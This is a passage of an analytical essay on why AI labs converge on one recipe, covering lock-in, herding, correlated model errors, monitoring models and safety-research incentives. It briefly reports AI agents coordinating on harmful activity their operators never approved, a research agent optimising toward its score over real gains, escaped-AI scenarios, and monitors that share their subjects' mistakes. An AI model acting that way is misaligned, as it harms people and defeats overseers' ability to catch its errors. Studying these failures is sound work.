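The recipe's success shows that it was a good choice, but not that the alternatives were worse, because hardly anyone has spent comparable sums on them. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 2. Everyone who compares the two will choose A. After 20 adoptions, A is worth 30 to the next user and B is still worth 4. With the same 20 adoptions, B would have been worth 44. The 20 users would have received 460 in total from B, compared with 390 from A.

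Arthur gives the example of the petrol car, which gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Some later engineering studies suggested that steam might have been at least as good with the same development, but it never got that development, so nobody can be sure.

Critics of this literature use a stricter test. An encyclopedia article on FindLaw argues that lock-in is harmful only if there is a better alternative that people know about and could switch to at modest cost. AI has no clear case by that standard, because nobody has identified a replacement for the whole recipe that is known to be better, and developers have been able to adopt linear attention when they thought it worthwhile. But the test excludes alternatives that would be better after ten years of investment, the kind that concerns Arthur.

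Acemoglu warns that several cases in which more variety in research would have led to better results don't prove that it was a good choice beforehand. The few researchers who stayed with deep learning through decades of little support eventually succeeded, but those who stayed with ideas that never worked are mostly forgotten.

A lab could learn more by training an alternative at several sizes and comparing its rate of improvement with a transformer's. In the example, a single early test would favour A, but a few more would show that B gains twice as much with each adoption. Tests on small models may not be enough, though, because MiniMax found that one weakness of linear attention appeared only at a larger size. Somebody may therefore have to pay for a frontier-sized model to find out whether an alternative works at that size.

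## Following other labs: herding, careers and investors

A lab that can't afford to test an alternative at full scale can still look at what other labs have chosen. If several well-informed companies use the dominant recipe, they probably have good reasons. But some may have adopted it because earlier companies did, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems.

### How a cascade starts

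Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. They all start out thinking that A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what the first one's tip was. It cancels out her own, so she falls back on the initial odds and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

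If the second person had followed her own tip, everyone after her would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality", because people who join the crowd don't consider the loss to those behind them, who never get to use the joiners' information. He suspects something similar happens when academics choose a topic because it is "hot".

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies the same effect. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for people to copy earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests. The paper's simplest model can be applied to AI labs that choose one after another between approaches A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Suppose each lab runs a private test that identifies the better approach 60 percent of the time. It can see what earlier labs chose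 but not their test results.

The first lab follows its test. If the second lab's test favours the same approach, the second lab chooses it too. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second lab flips a coin. Suppose both choose A. A third lab whose own test favours B still puts the chance that A is better at 53 percent, so it chooses A, and so does every lab after it. If the first two labs choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third lab is in the same position as the first.

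| Labs that have chosen | Cascade on the better approach | No cascade yet | Cascade on the worse approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 5.8% | 34.7% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 0.1% | 36.8% |

The chance of a wrong cascade levels off at 0.28/(1 − 0.24), or about 37 percent. A lab that relied only on its own test would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so watching even a hundred other labs barely helps. If nine labs chose without seeing one another's choices, a tenth lab that saw all nine would be wrong only 27 percent of the time. Banerjee finds that everyone may be better off if the first few people cannot see what the others do. Secrecy among AI labs could have this benefit when an idea is new.

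A respected leader can make the problem worse. Suppose OpenAI chooses first and its tests are right 61 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for everyone else. Every other lab then copies OpenAI's choice, so the field is right 61 percent of the time. If OpenAI's tests were right only 59 percent of the time, the second lab would trust its own tests, later labs would learn from both choices, and the field would settle on the better approach 66 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

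### How well AI labs fit the model

A cascade stays fragile, unlike Arthur's technologies, which become harder to displace as more people adopt them. Choices made after a cascade starts add no evidence, so a newcomer learns no more from a thousand labs on approach A than from the first two. One public test result can therefore make the next lab consult its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if private tests are right 75 percent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public result per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. They mention a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

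Herding theory applies best when people choose in sequence, see what others do but not why, and have no other reason to conform. In Banerjee's model, they also find out whether they were right only after everyone has chosen. AI labs do choose roughly in sequence, but they often know one another's reasons from papers and staff who change jobs. They also have other reasons to conform, such as shared chips and software. Most importantly, they see results early. Customers and testers compare models constantly, and a lab that copies a bad method will see its scores fall. If reasoning RL had not worked, the labs that adopted it after o1 would have found out within a few training runs.

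However, this evidence covers only the methods that labs keep using. When labs drop an alternative after a disappointing small trial and publish nothing, outsiders see only that nobody uses it. A wrong cascade could then last a long time.

Such a belief can be overturned, as happened with more efficient attention mechanisms. Many observers dismissed them when MiniMax went back to full attention, but Moonshot had its own evidence and went on to build Kimi K3 with linear attention. Nobody has yet done the same with a replacement for the transformer itself.

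Labs can also divide their budgets, whereas Banerjee's diners must choose one restaurant. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that people generally converge on the right action if they can choose from a continuous range, since small differences in their actions reveal what they know. A lab that raised an alternative's share of its compute from 2 percent to 10 percent would give its rivals a useful hint, but they usually can't see such changes.

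### Herding or learning the same thing

Ten labs using one approach may have copied each other, or each may have concluded independently that it is best. In the example with 60 percent tests, if ten labs chose independently and all picked A, the probability that A is better would be 98 percent. If the first two labs started a cascade and the other eight followed, it would be only 63 percent. Copying isn't always a mistake. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that learning from others can also pool information efficiently.

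The best way to tell the two apart would be to examine each lab's own test results from before it chose. In a cascade, many labs would have adopted the popular approach even though their own tests favoured another. Labs that could not see what others were doing, such as DeepSeek when it worked on GRPO before o1, are also informative. A third sign is how labs react to minor news. If one modest paper made several labs change direction, their earlier agreement probably rested on little evidence, whereas labs with years of their own results would hardly react.

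By these standards, the labs seem to have learned the dominant recipe mostly from experience, having trained many generations of models with it and seen each one improve. Their shared belief that no other recipe would do better is more likely to come from herding, because few labs have tested alternatives at scale.

### Failing in company

Labs in a cascade are trying to choose the better approach, but managers may also copy others because they care about their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) considers managers who do this while ignoring substantial evidence of their own. As *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarises the reasoning, agreeing with others is a sign of ability because good managers all see parts of the same truth, while bad ones see unrelated noise. Copying also lets a manager who fails along with everyone else "share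 the blame".

Suppose half of all heads of research are good and half are poor. The good ones all see the same evidence, which points to the better of two approaches 80 percent of the time, and the poor ones are right half the time by luck. Two heads choose in turn, and outsiders assume that both follow their own evidence. Once the outsiders know which approach was better, they put these odds on the second head being good:

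| | First head chose the better approach | First head chose the worse approach |
|---|---|---|
| Second head chose the better approach | 65% | 53% |
| Second head chose the worse approach | 13% | 46% |

If both heads fail, the second head's reputation falls only slightly from its initial 50 percent, but if she fails alone it falls sharply. Now suppose the first head has chosen A and the second head's evidence favours B, so that the two approaches are equally likely to be better. Her reputation will average 33 percent if she chooses B and 56 percent if she copies the first head. She would have to be about 88 percent sure that B is better before choosing it. Outsiders might realise this and stop drawing any conclusion when she copies, but her reputation would then stay at 50 percent, which is still better than 33.

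Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required good managers to make the same mistakes. In a comment on their paper, also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that this is required only in a special case. If one option starts out as the favourite, a manager may copy the previous manager even when their evidence is independent. The dominant recipe is clearly the favourite in AI, so the herding argument doesn't depend on good AI researchers making the same mistakes.

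The reputational argument for herding depends on how much a lone success is worth. In the table, outsiders think less of someone who succeeds alone than of someone who succeeds with others. AI researchers who succeed first seem to fare much better than that, both in fame and in raising money. The argument therefore fits a salaried division head at a large company better than a founder who owns shares in a new one. More public test results would help break a cascade, but they wouldn't make the division head more willing to gamble unless her superiors also judged her on how good the gamble had looked beforehand.

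Investors in AI start-ups may be more prone to cascades than the labs are. They can see who has invested and at what valuation, but not why, and they may wait years to learn whether the investment was good. SSI's valuation, for example, rose steeply while the company had no revenue or published research. Later investors may have seen private results, or they may have relied mainly on Sutskever's record and on earlier investors. If they were herding, the herding made AI research more varied, because the money went to a company that says it is doing something different. But such funding could disappear quickly after one piece of bad news.

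### Jerry Tworek's account

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and worked on the reasoning research that led to o1. He announced his departure on 5 January 2026 and explained it a few days later in the Core Memory podcast episode *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He had found it hard to keep doing high-risk work as OpenAI became more conservative, and he thinks large AI companies in general have become more conservative too.

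He gives three reasons, according to The Decoder. Companies have to keep showing strength to hold on to users and justify their spending on chips. Organisation charts limit what research is possible, because each team has its own responsibilities and projects across teams are hard to carry out. Pay has also become "pretty crazy", in his words, so researchers avoid risking their jobs and look for short-term wins.

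Higher pay gives a researcher more to lose if a project fails. Suppose a failed project adds ten percentage points to her chance of losing her job. If she earns $4 million a year more than she could elsewhere, that risk costs her an average of $400,000 a year, compared with $10,000 if she earns only $100,000 more. But someone who has earned that much can also afford to leave, as Tworek did. Shares that employees lose by leaving early may do more to keep them cautious than high pay does. OpenAI has reportedly dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, and The Decoder suggests that this could encourage risk-taking.

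Tworek knows OpenAI from the inside but has less direct knowledge of its rivals. He wants to work on new architectures and continual learning, so he has a stake in the claim that large labs neglect them. His own career is partial evidence against that claim, since OpenAI backed the work that became o1 before any rival had released a reasoning model. He also admires Anthropic for its focus and its success in coding, a problem that many labs are working on. Sutskever's similar complaint adds some support, but less than an independent one would, because Sutskever used to be Tworek's boss and Tworek quotes his views on the podcast.

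In an earlier episode, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes ranking some 300 internal projects that compete for compute. A list that long has room for many unusual ideas. But if all projects compete in a single ranking, one that a few people love and most people doubt may never get enough compute to show that it works. To know whether Tworek is right, outsiders would need to see which projects ranked lowest and how much compute they got.

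### When AI systems propose the experiments

AI systems now propose and run some of the labs' experiments. If the systems generate similar ideas, labs could end up with similar projects without copying anyone.

The largest measurement so far is by Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They used five language models and five ways of prompting them to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the ideas in each area were. The average distance was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers in the same areas, a difference of 7.5 percent. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart, so using another company's model closed only about a third of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a narrower range than the other four models, which were fairly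 small open-weight models.

Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas addressed a question not found in the five papers the model started from, while 90.4 percent used a new method. Agents that work this way might add more to crowding than to correlation, because they find new ways to answer questions that researchers are already asking.

A narrow range of ideas matters more when the missing ideas are good. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) finds the same gaps across 66 models, and the human ideas that fell into those gaps did not seem to be of lower quality. People who worked with an AI did not fill the gaps either.

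In other studies, agents also carried out the research. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave agents open problems in machine learning, including continual learning. In more than 20 runs on that problem, every method trained a small add-on to the model and penalised changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, although the methods had different names and the instructions had encouraged the agents to look for inspiration in the literature. The agents often seemed to take their approach from the example code they received and stay with it.

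In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit training code for 500 rounds, keeping the edits that improved a score. The number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent, although the edits looked as varied at the end as at the beginning. By round 300, the score had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as results on separate tests, so the model had partly settled on changes that helped only with that score.

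Agents can vary more than this when they do not share a history. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on a programming problem. Each run mostly stayed with one type of solution, but the eight runs settled on five different types, and their best scores ranged from 68 to 100.

The clearest evidence against the worry comes from social science. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent ran 20 times. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex. But the agents chose only how to analyse the question they were given. Tang and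 Yang found the least novelty in deciding which questions are worth asking, which this study did not test.

None of these studies measures what AI labs choose to work on. The labs also have stronger models than the studies used, and their own staff still influence which ideas get a large budget. Agents can produce far more ideas than people can, so a lab might find more distinct ideas among 10,000 similar suggestions than among 50 varied ones. But labs that look only at the quality of each idea could miss a loss of variety. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that each idea can score well for novelty while the pool as a whole becomes less varied. In a small pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), an AI suggested research directions to 24 researchers, and four of them got ideas that repeated someone else's.

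A lab can try to keep its own search from settling on the first type of solution it finds. Cai and colleagues periodically started four new copies of an agent with its files but not its conversation history, then continued with the copy that scored best. With the same computing budget, this raised the average score on 13 tasks from 0.47 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the one search they illustrate, the agent moved between types of solution instead of staying with the first. Two labs that did this might still converge if they used the same benchmark to pick the best copy.

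## When similar approaches reduce risk and when they add to it

Dasgupta and Maskin's case against similar projects assumes that society keeps the best result and can ignore the rest. But society may not be able to ignore the worst result in AI, because one lab losing control of a dangerous system could cause a disaster even if four others were careful. Some people who worry about such disasters therefore think it is lucky that the leading labs build AI in similar ways.

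The argument that similar approaches reduce risk has two parts. If the labs share one approach, the world is in danger only if that approach is dangerous, whereas with four approaches, any of them could cause a disaster. Safety researchers would also have an easier job, because they would have only one kind of system to understand and could apply what they learn at every lab.

On this argument, secrecy adds to the risk, because labs that cannot read each other's work may adopt different approaches. A lab well behind the leaders can also add more risk than another leader would. Suppose four labs share a design with a 2 percent chance of disaster. If a fifth lab adopts the same design and always has the same outcome, the total risk stays at 2 percent. If it builds something different with only a 1 percent chance of disaster, the total rises to almost 3 percent.

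### One failure or several

Suppose each of five labs has a 2 percent chance of failing dangerously. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If the labs always fail together, it is 2 percent. The table also includes a middle case with a correlation of 0.5, where the five labs are equally likely to share a single outcome or to have independent outcomes.

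| Disaster happens if | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one lab fails | 9.6% | 5.8% | 2% |
| At least two labs fail | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2% |
| All five labs fail | About 1 in 300 million | 1.0% | 2% |

Only the first row supports the argument. If society could survive one failure but not two, labs that always fail together would be about five times as dangerous as labs that fail independently.

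The same conflict arises when results vary in quality. The better and worse of two results, x₁ and x₂, always add up to x₁ + x₂, so if each lab's average result stays the same, any change that raises the expected value of the better one lowers that of the worse one by an equal amount. In the earlier example with results worth $4 billion or $10 billion, moving to independent paths raises the better result from $7 billion to $8.5 billion on average and lowers the worse one from $7 billion to $5.5 billion. Labs should therefore take different approaches if society gets the better of their results, but similar approaches if it gets the worse one.

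Gan assumes the worst-result case, since a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Gan also finds another advantage of similarity. If every lab published its findings immediately, all would work from one shared frontier. They would slow down to the pace that a common rule would set, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Real labs publish late and keep some work private, so they would get only part of this benefit.

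### When somebody has to succeed

A second lab with a sound system might stop a disaster at the first, for example by finding the flaw or defending other computers against an escaped AI. Let q be the chance that this works. With five independent labs, the risk of an unstopped disaster is about 9.6 percent × (1 − q). With five labs that always fail together, the risk stays at 2 percent because no lab is left to help. Independent designs are therefore safer if q is above 79 percent. With two labs, the threshold is 50 percent.

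Much of the disagreement is about the value of q. People who expect a runaway AI to overpower everyone quickly will think q is close to zero and prefer that labs take similar approaches. Those who expect disasters to resemble large cyberattacks, which defenders can contain, will want a defender whose system doesn't have the same vulnerability. A lab that could control its AI could also help before anything went wrong, by testing its rivals' systems or by winning their customers with proof that its own were safer.

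Job applicants are a small example of the best-result case, since they need only one employer to say yes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so careful human recruiters would also have agreed to reject many of them.

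Society might also need a fallback for the dominant approach itself. If researchers discovered that large models trained with reasoning RL could not be made safe, having another approach nearly ready would make it easier for governments to stop the use of those models.

### A flaw that everyone shares

The 2 percent figure for similar labs assumes that they all fail or none do, but a shared flaw may cause a disaster only in some circumstances. Suppose a design has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flawed design has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at any one lab, depending on how that lab uses it. Each lab's risk is still 2 percent. If all five share the design, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 6.7 percent. That is lower than the 9.6 percent for independent designs, but well above 2 percent. The chance of two or more disasters is 2.6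 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for independent designs.

Similar designs have an advantage if disasters don't all happen at once, because other labs can learn about their own systems from the first failure. This helps only if that failure is survivable, the affected lab reports it, and the others have time to act.

Copies of a single model can fail at almost the same time. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) cite a 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few of the agents refused. The attack shows the risk of relying on near-identical agents, but it is weaker evidence about models from different companies.

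Some weaknesses carry over between companies' models. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) discusses earlier research in which jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, worked on more than one model. It also mentions a comparison of ten models from four families that found little similarity in their biases, which suggests that similar approaches don't produce all the same flaws.

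The arithmetic also assumes that each lab's risk is 2 percent whichever approach it uses. The labs adopted the dominant recipe because it worked and made money, so it may not be the safest. If the shared approach had a 10 percent chance of disaster, five labs that always failed together would be slightly more dangerous than five independent labs with 2 percent each.

### Whether safety methods carry over

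Suppose safety researchers can study only one design, and doing so halves its risk. If all five labs use that design and fail or succeed together, the total risk falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. If each lab has its own design, the total falls only from 9.6 to 8.7 percent. This second reason for welcoming similarity holds even if one failure isn't enough to cause a disaster, because a safer design still makes failures less likely.

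The benefit depends on how much of a finding another lab can use. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used the same technique to train probes on 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Probes are simple formulas that use the numbers inside a model to estimate whether a statement is true. Two probes jointly accepted 9 percent of false statements, compared with 13 percent for two models' written answers.

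So the technique worked across companies, although researchers must fit a new probe to each model. Gorbett and colleagues built a detector for shared mistakes that transferred less well. Given one shared mistake and one correct agreement, it rated the mistake as more suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of question, but only 64 to 66 percent of the time on new kinds, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

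Labs that share a broad recipe can still differ in ways that matter for safety. They can train on different tasks, and a tool for studying full attention may need changes before it works on Kimi K3's linear attention. Findings about today's models may also fail on the next generation, even if every lab keeps the same recipe. In that case, safety researchers would learn more from testing an idea on several designs than from confirming it repeatedly on one. Similarity also helps attackers, since a jailbreak that works on every lab's models is worth more effort to find.

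### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often AI models give the same wrong answers, though nobody can measure the correlation between AI disasters. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

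Being from the same company raised models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

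These results suggest that choosing another supplier gives a customer less protection than it seems to. They don't show that the dominant recipe is responsible, because the studies had no comparable group of models built differently. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because a plausible wrong answer attracts people too. As models improve, the questions they still miss may be mostly those with a tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key.

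Comparing models two at a time can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in the first case | Models that are wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

Suppose three models answer the same four questions. Each model gets two wrong, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. All three could still fail together on one question or on none, depending on which questions each gets wrong. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails.

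Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the best available in mid-2026. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent, but even the low end is above the prediction. If society needs only one good answer, adding another similar model may help less than the pairwise correlations imply.

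Choosing between models can still help when there are fewer of them. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 615 business questions. The best single model scored 88.4 percent on average. Taking the best of the three answers to each question would have raised this to 92.8 percent, although a user without the answer key couldn't reliably identify that answer. On 7 percent of the questions, none of the three models scored above 70 percent.

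### Models that check other models

AI developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another. The second model is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, so it is less useful when it makes the same ones. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Models similar to the judge were often more accurate, which explained part of the effect, but it remained after adjusting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

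Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of a panel of nine models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. The panel therefore provided as much independent information as about 2.2 uncorrelated judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In half of these shared mistakes, the models labelled two statements contradictory when they weren't.

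Gorbett and colleagues show why a judge from another company may not solve the problem. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false statement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false statements. With another type, shared mistakes rose slightly. For two models that each accept 10 percent of false statements, the formula predicts that the same change in correlation would reduce shared mistakes from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.0 percent, so making judges more accurate can help more than making them more independent.

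Diversity has a clearer benefit when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs. The strong models improved more when the two models in a pair made less similar mistakes, probably because the two had learned different things.

### Similar answers to open questions

Other studies use questions with no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. They measured how close the responses were in meaning, using the same kind of numerical comparison as Tang and Yang. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the highest score. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

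Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the original study used too weak a comparison because it compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32 percent had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The river metaphor was also still common, appearing in 80 percent of the 750 time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, and different prompts produced more variety.

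The Hivemind study had no human responses for comparison. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another far more than the people's did.

The similarity may be increasing. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues at Duke University tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing models from different companies that came out at about the same time. When the models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between responses fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the Hivemind study's requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction was the same in all 1,000 random selections of models, but each model answered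 each prompt only once, and the small second decline makes it hard to call this a general trend.

### From similar answers to similar research

These results may not mean that the labs do the same research, because models can become alike in several other ways. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or text produced by other models. Jiang told KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'* that the main cause was the stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer, because it favours safe, consensus responses. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, reports that Wenger's group found more similarity between models whose training data overlapped more. Two labs could run different experiments and still produce models that use the same river metaphor because both trained on the same web pages.

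Labs can also do similar research and release models that sound different. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* describes a test that used word choice to identify which model wrote a text, with 97 percent accuracy. This is compatible with the Hivemind results, since two writers can express the same idea in different styles. How similar the models are therefore depends on what one measures.

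Similarity of meaning may not predict shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou collected responses from 38 models to open-ended requests, then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions. They compared the meanings of the responses and also measured how much better two models' responses could be compressed together than separately, adjusting for length and character frequency. Pairs that were less alike by the compression measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. After the researchers accounted for that measure, differences in meaning predicted no further reduction. Groups of five models chosen with the compression measure also gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The association was modest, and the measure provides only indirect evidence, drawn from text, of how the models work.

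Model outputs also provide no information about abandoned or unreleased research, so they cannot show whether the labs' research bets are correlated. Evaluators could find out whether the labs' dangerous failures are correlated by giving every lab's models the same safety tests and publishing the result of each test case. Goel and colleagues call for this kind of detail in ordinary benchmarks. If models from five labs each fail 2 percent of the test cases, they could all be failing the same cases or each failing different ones, and the right safeguards depend on which.

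## Safety research: what the labs share and what they neglect

Safety research, meaning technical work to stop AI systems from causing large-scale accidents or helping people misuse them, often lacks the prize that drives the contests in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. A lab that finds a better way to train coding agents can sell better agents, but finding a way to tell whether a model is lying may bring in hardly any new subscriptions. Once the lab publishes that method, its rivals can use it for free.

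### Waiting for somebody else to do it

Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals in AI models would cost $10 million to develop. Once published, it would reduce the risk of an industry-wide disaster, a benefit worth $12 million to each of five labs. A lab gains $2 million if it develops the method itself and $12 million if another lab does. If the labs decide separately and are all equally likely to develop the method, each expects to gain the same from developing it as from leaving it to the others when every lab has a 4.5 percent chance of developing it. The chance that nobody develops the method is then about 80 percent, although the labs together would gain $50 million if one of them did. With only two labs, that chance would be 69 percent.

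Labs spend too little on safety research because most of the benefit goes to their rivals, whereas firms in a race spend too much because part of what they win is taken from their rivals. The bias towards similar projects should also be weaker in safety research, as it is when labs can copy one another's discoveries.

However, some safety work also improves products. Suppose every project costs a lab $10 million and each lab receives 5 percent of any safety benefit. Topic A is training models to follow instructions more reliably, and topic B is preventing accidents between agents from different companies.

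| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit to society from the first project | $40 million | $100 million |
| Extra sales for each lab that does the work | $12 million | None |
| First lab's gain after costs | +$4 million | −$5 million |
| Each later lab's gain after costs | +$2 million | −$10 million |

All five labs work on A and none on B. If one of them moved to B, it would be $7 million worse off, while society would gain $100 million in safety and lose one lab's improvement to its product. If the labs also keep their work on A secret for commercial reasons, they will repeat one another's experiments.

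By this reasoning, we would expect labs to crowd into safety topics that improve their products, protect their reputations or satisfy regulators. We would expect them to neglect topics whose benefits come late or go mostly to others, and topics that would require abandoning the dominant approach to building AI. This prediction could be wrong if founders and staff care about safety for its own sake.

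Safety research must also compete for chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that initially gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator who wants more safety research can take the compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also delays better models, so taking it from customers is better if they would gain a lot from getting those models sooner. In the main example, taking compute from customers and spending it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a less pessimistic assumption. These figures depend on risk judgements from a scenario. The model also treats safety knowledge as a single stock, so it can help decide how much safety research a lab should do but not which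 kinds.

Past promises about how much compute would go to safety research have been unreliable. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. By September 2024, the company had disbanded its Superalignment team.

### Eighty papers from three labs

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and searched a preprint server for keywords in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. The revised version, which corrects a coding error that had left out some papers, sorts 80 papers into nine categories. They added two categories that outside researchers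 had explored but none of the 80 papers covered. They also considered how each category affects a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products, and forecast which would grow.

| Approach | What researchers do | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, with AI help where people can't judge | 31 | Stays popular |
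| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what the numbers inside a model represent | 19 | Stays popular |
| Robustness | Make models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays popular |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Stays popular |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain resources or control | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Get models to report what they believe | 3 | Some growth |
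| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Build AI on principles that make it easier to prove safe | 2 | Stays neglected |
| Model organisms | Build deliberately flawed models to study | 1 | Stays neglected |
| Control | Prevent harm even if a model has bad goals | 0 | Some growth |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Stays neglected |

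The top of the table mostly fits the theory. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots far more helpful. Robust models are easier to sell for important jobs, and governments increasingly ask for safety evaluations. Interpretability fits less well because customers hardly notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than commercial incentives.

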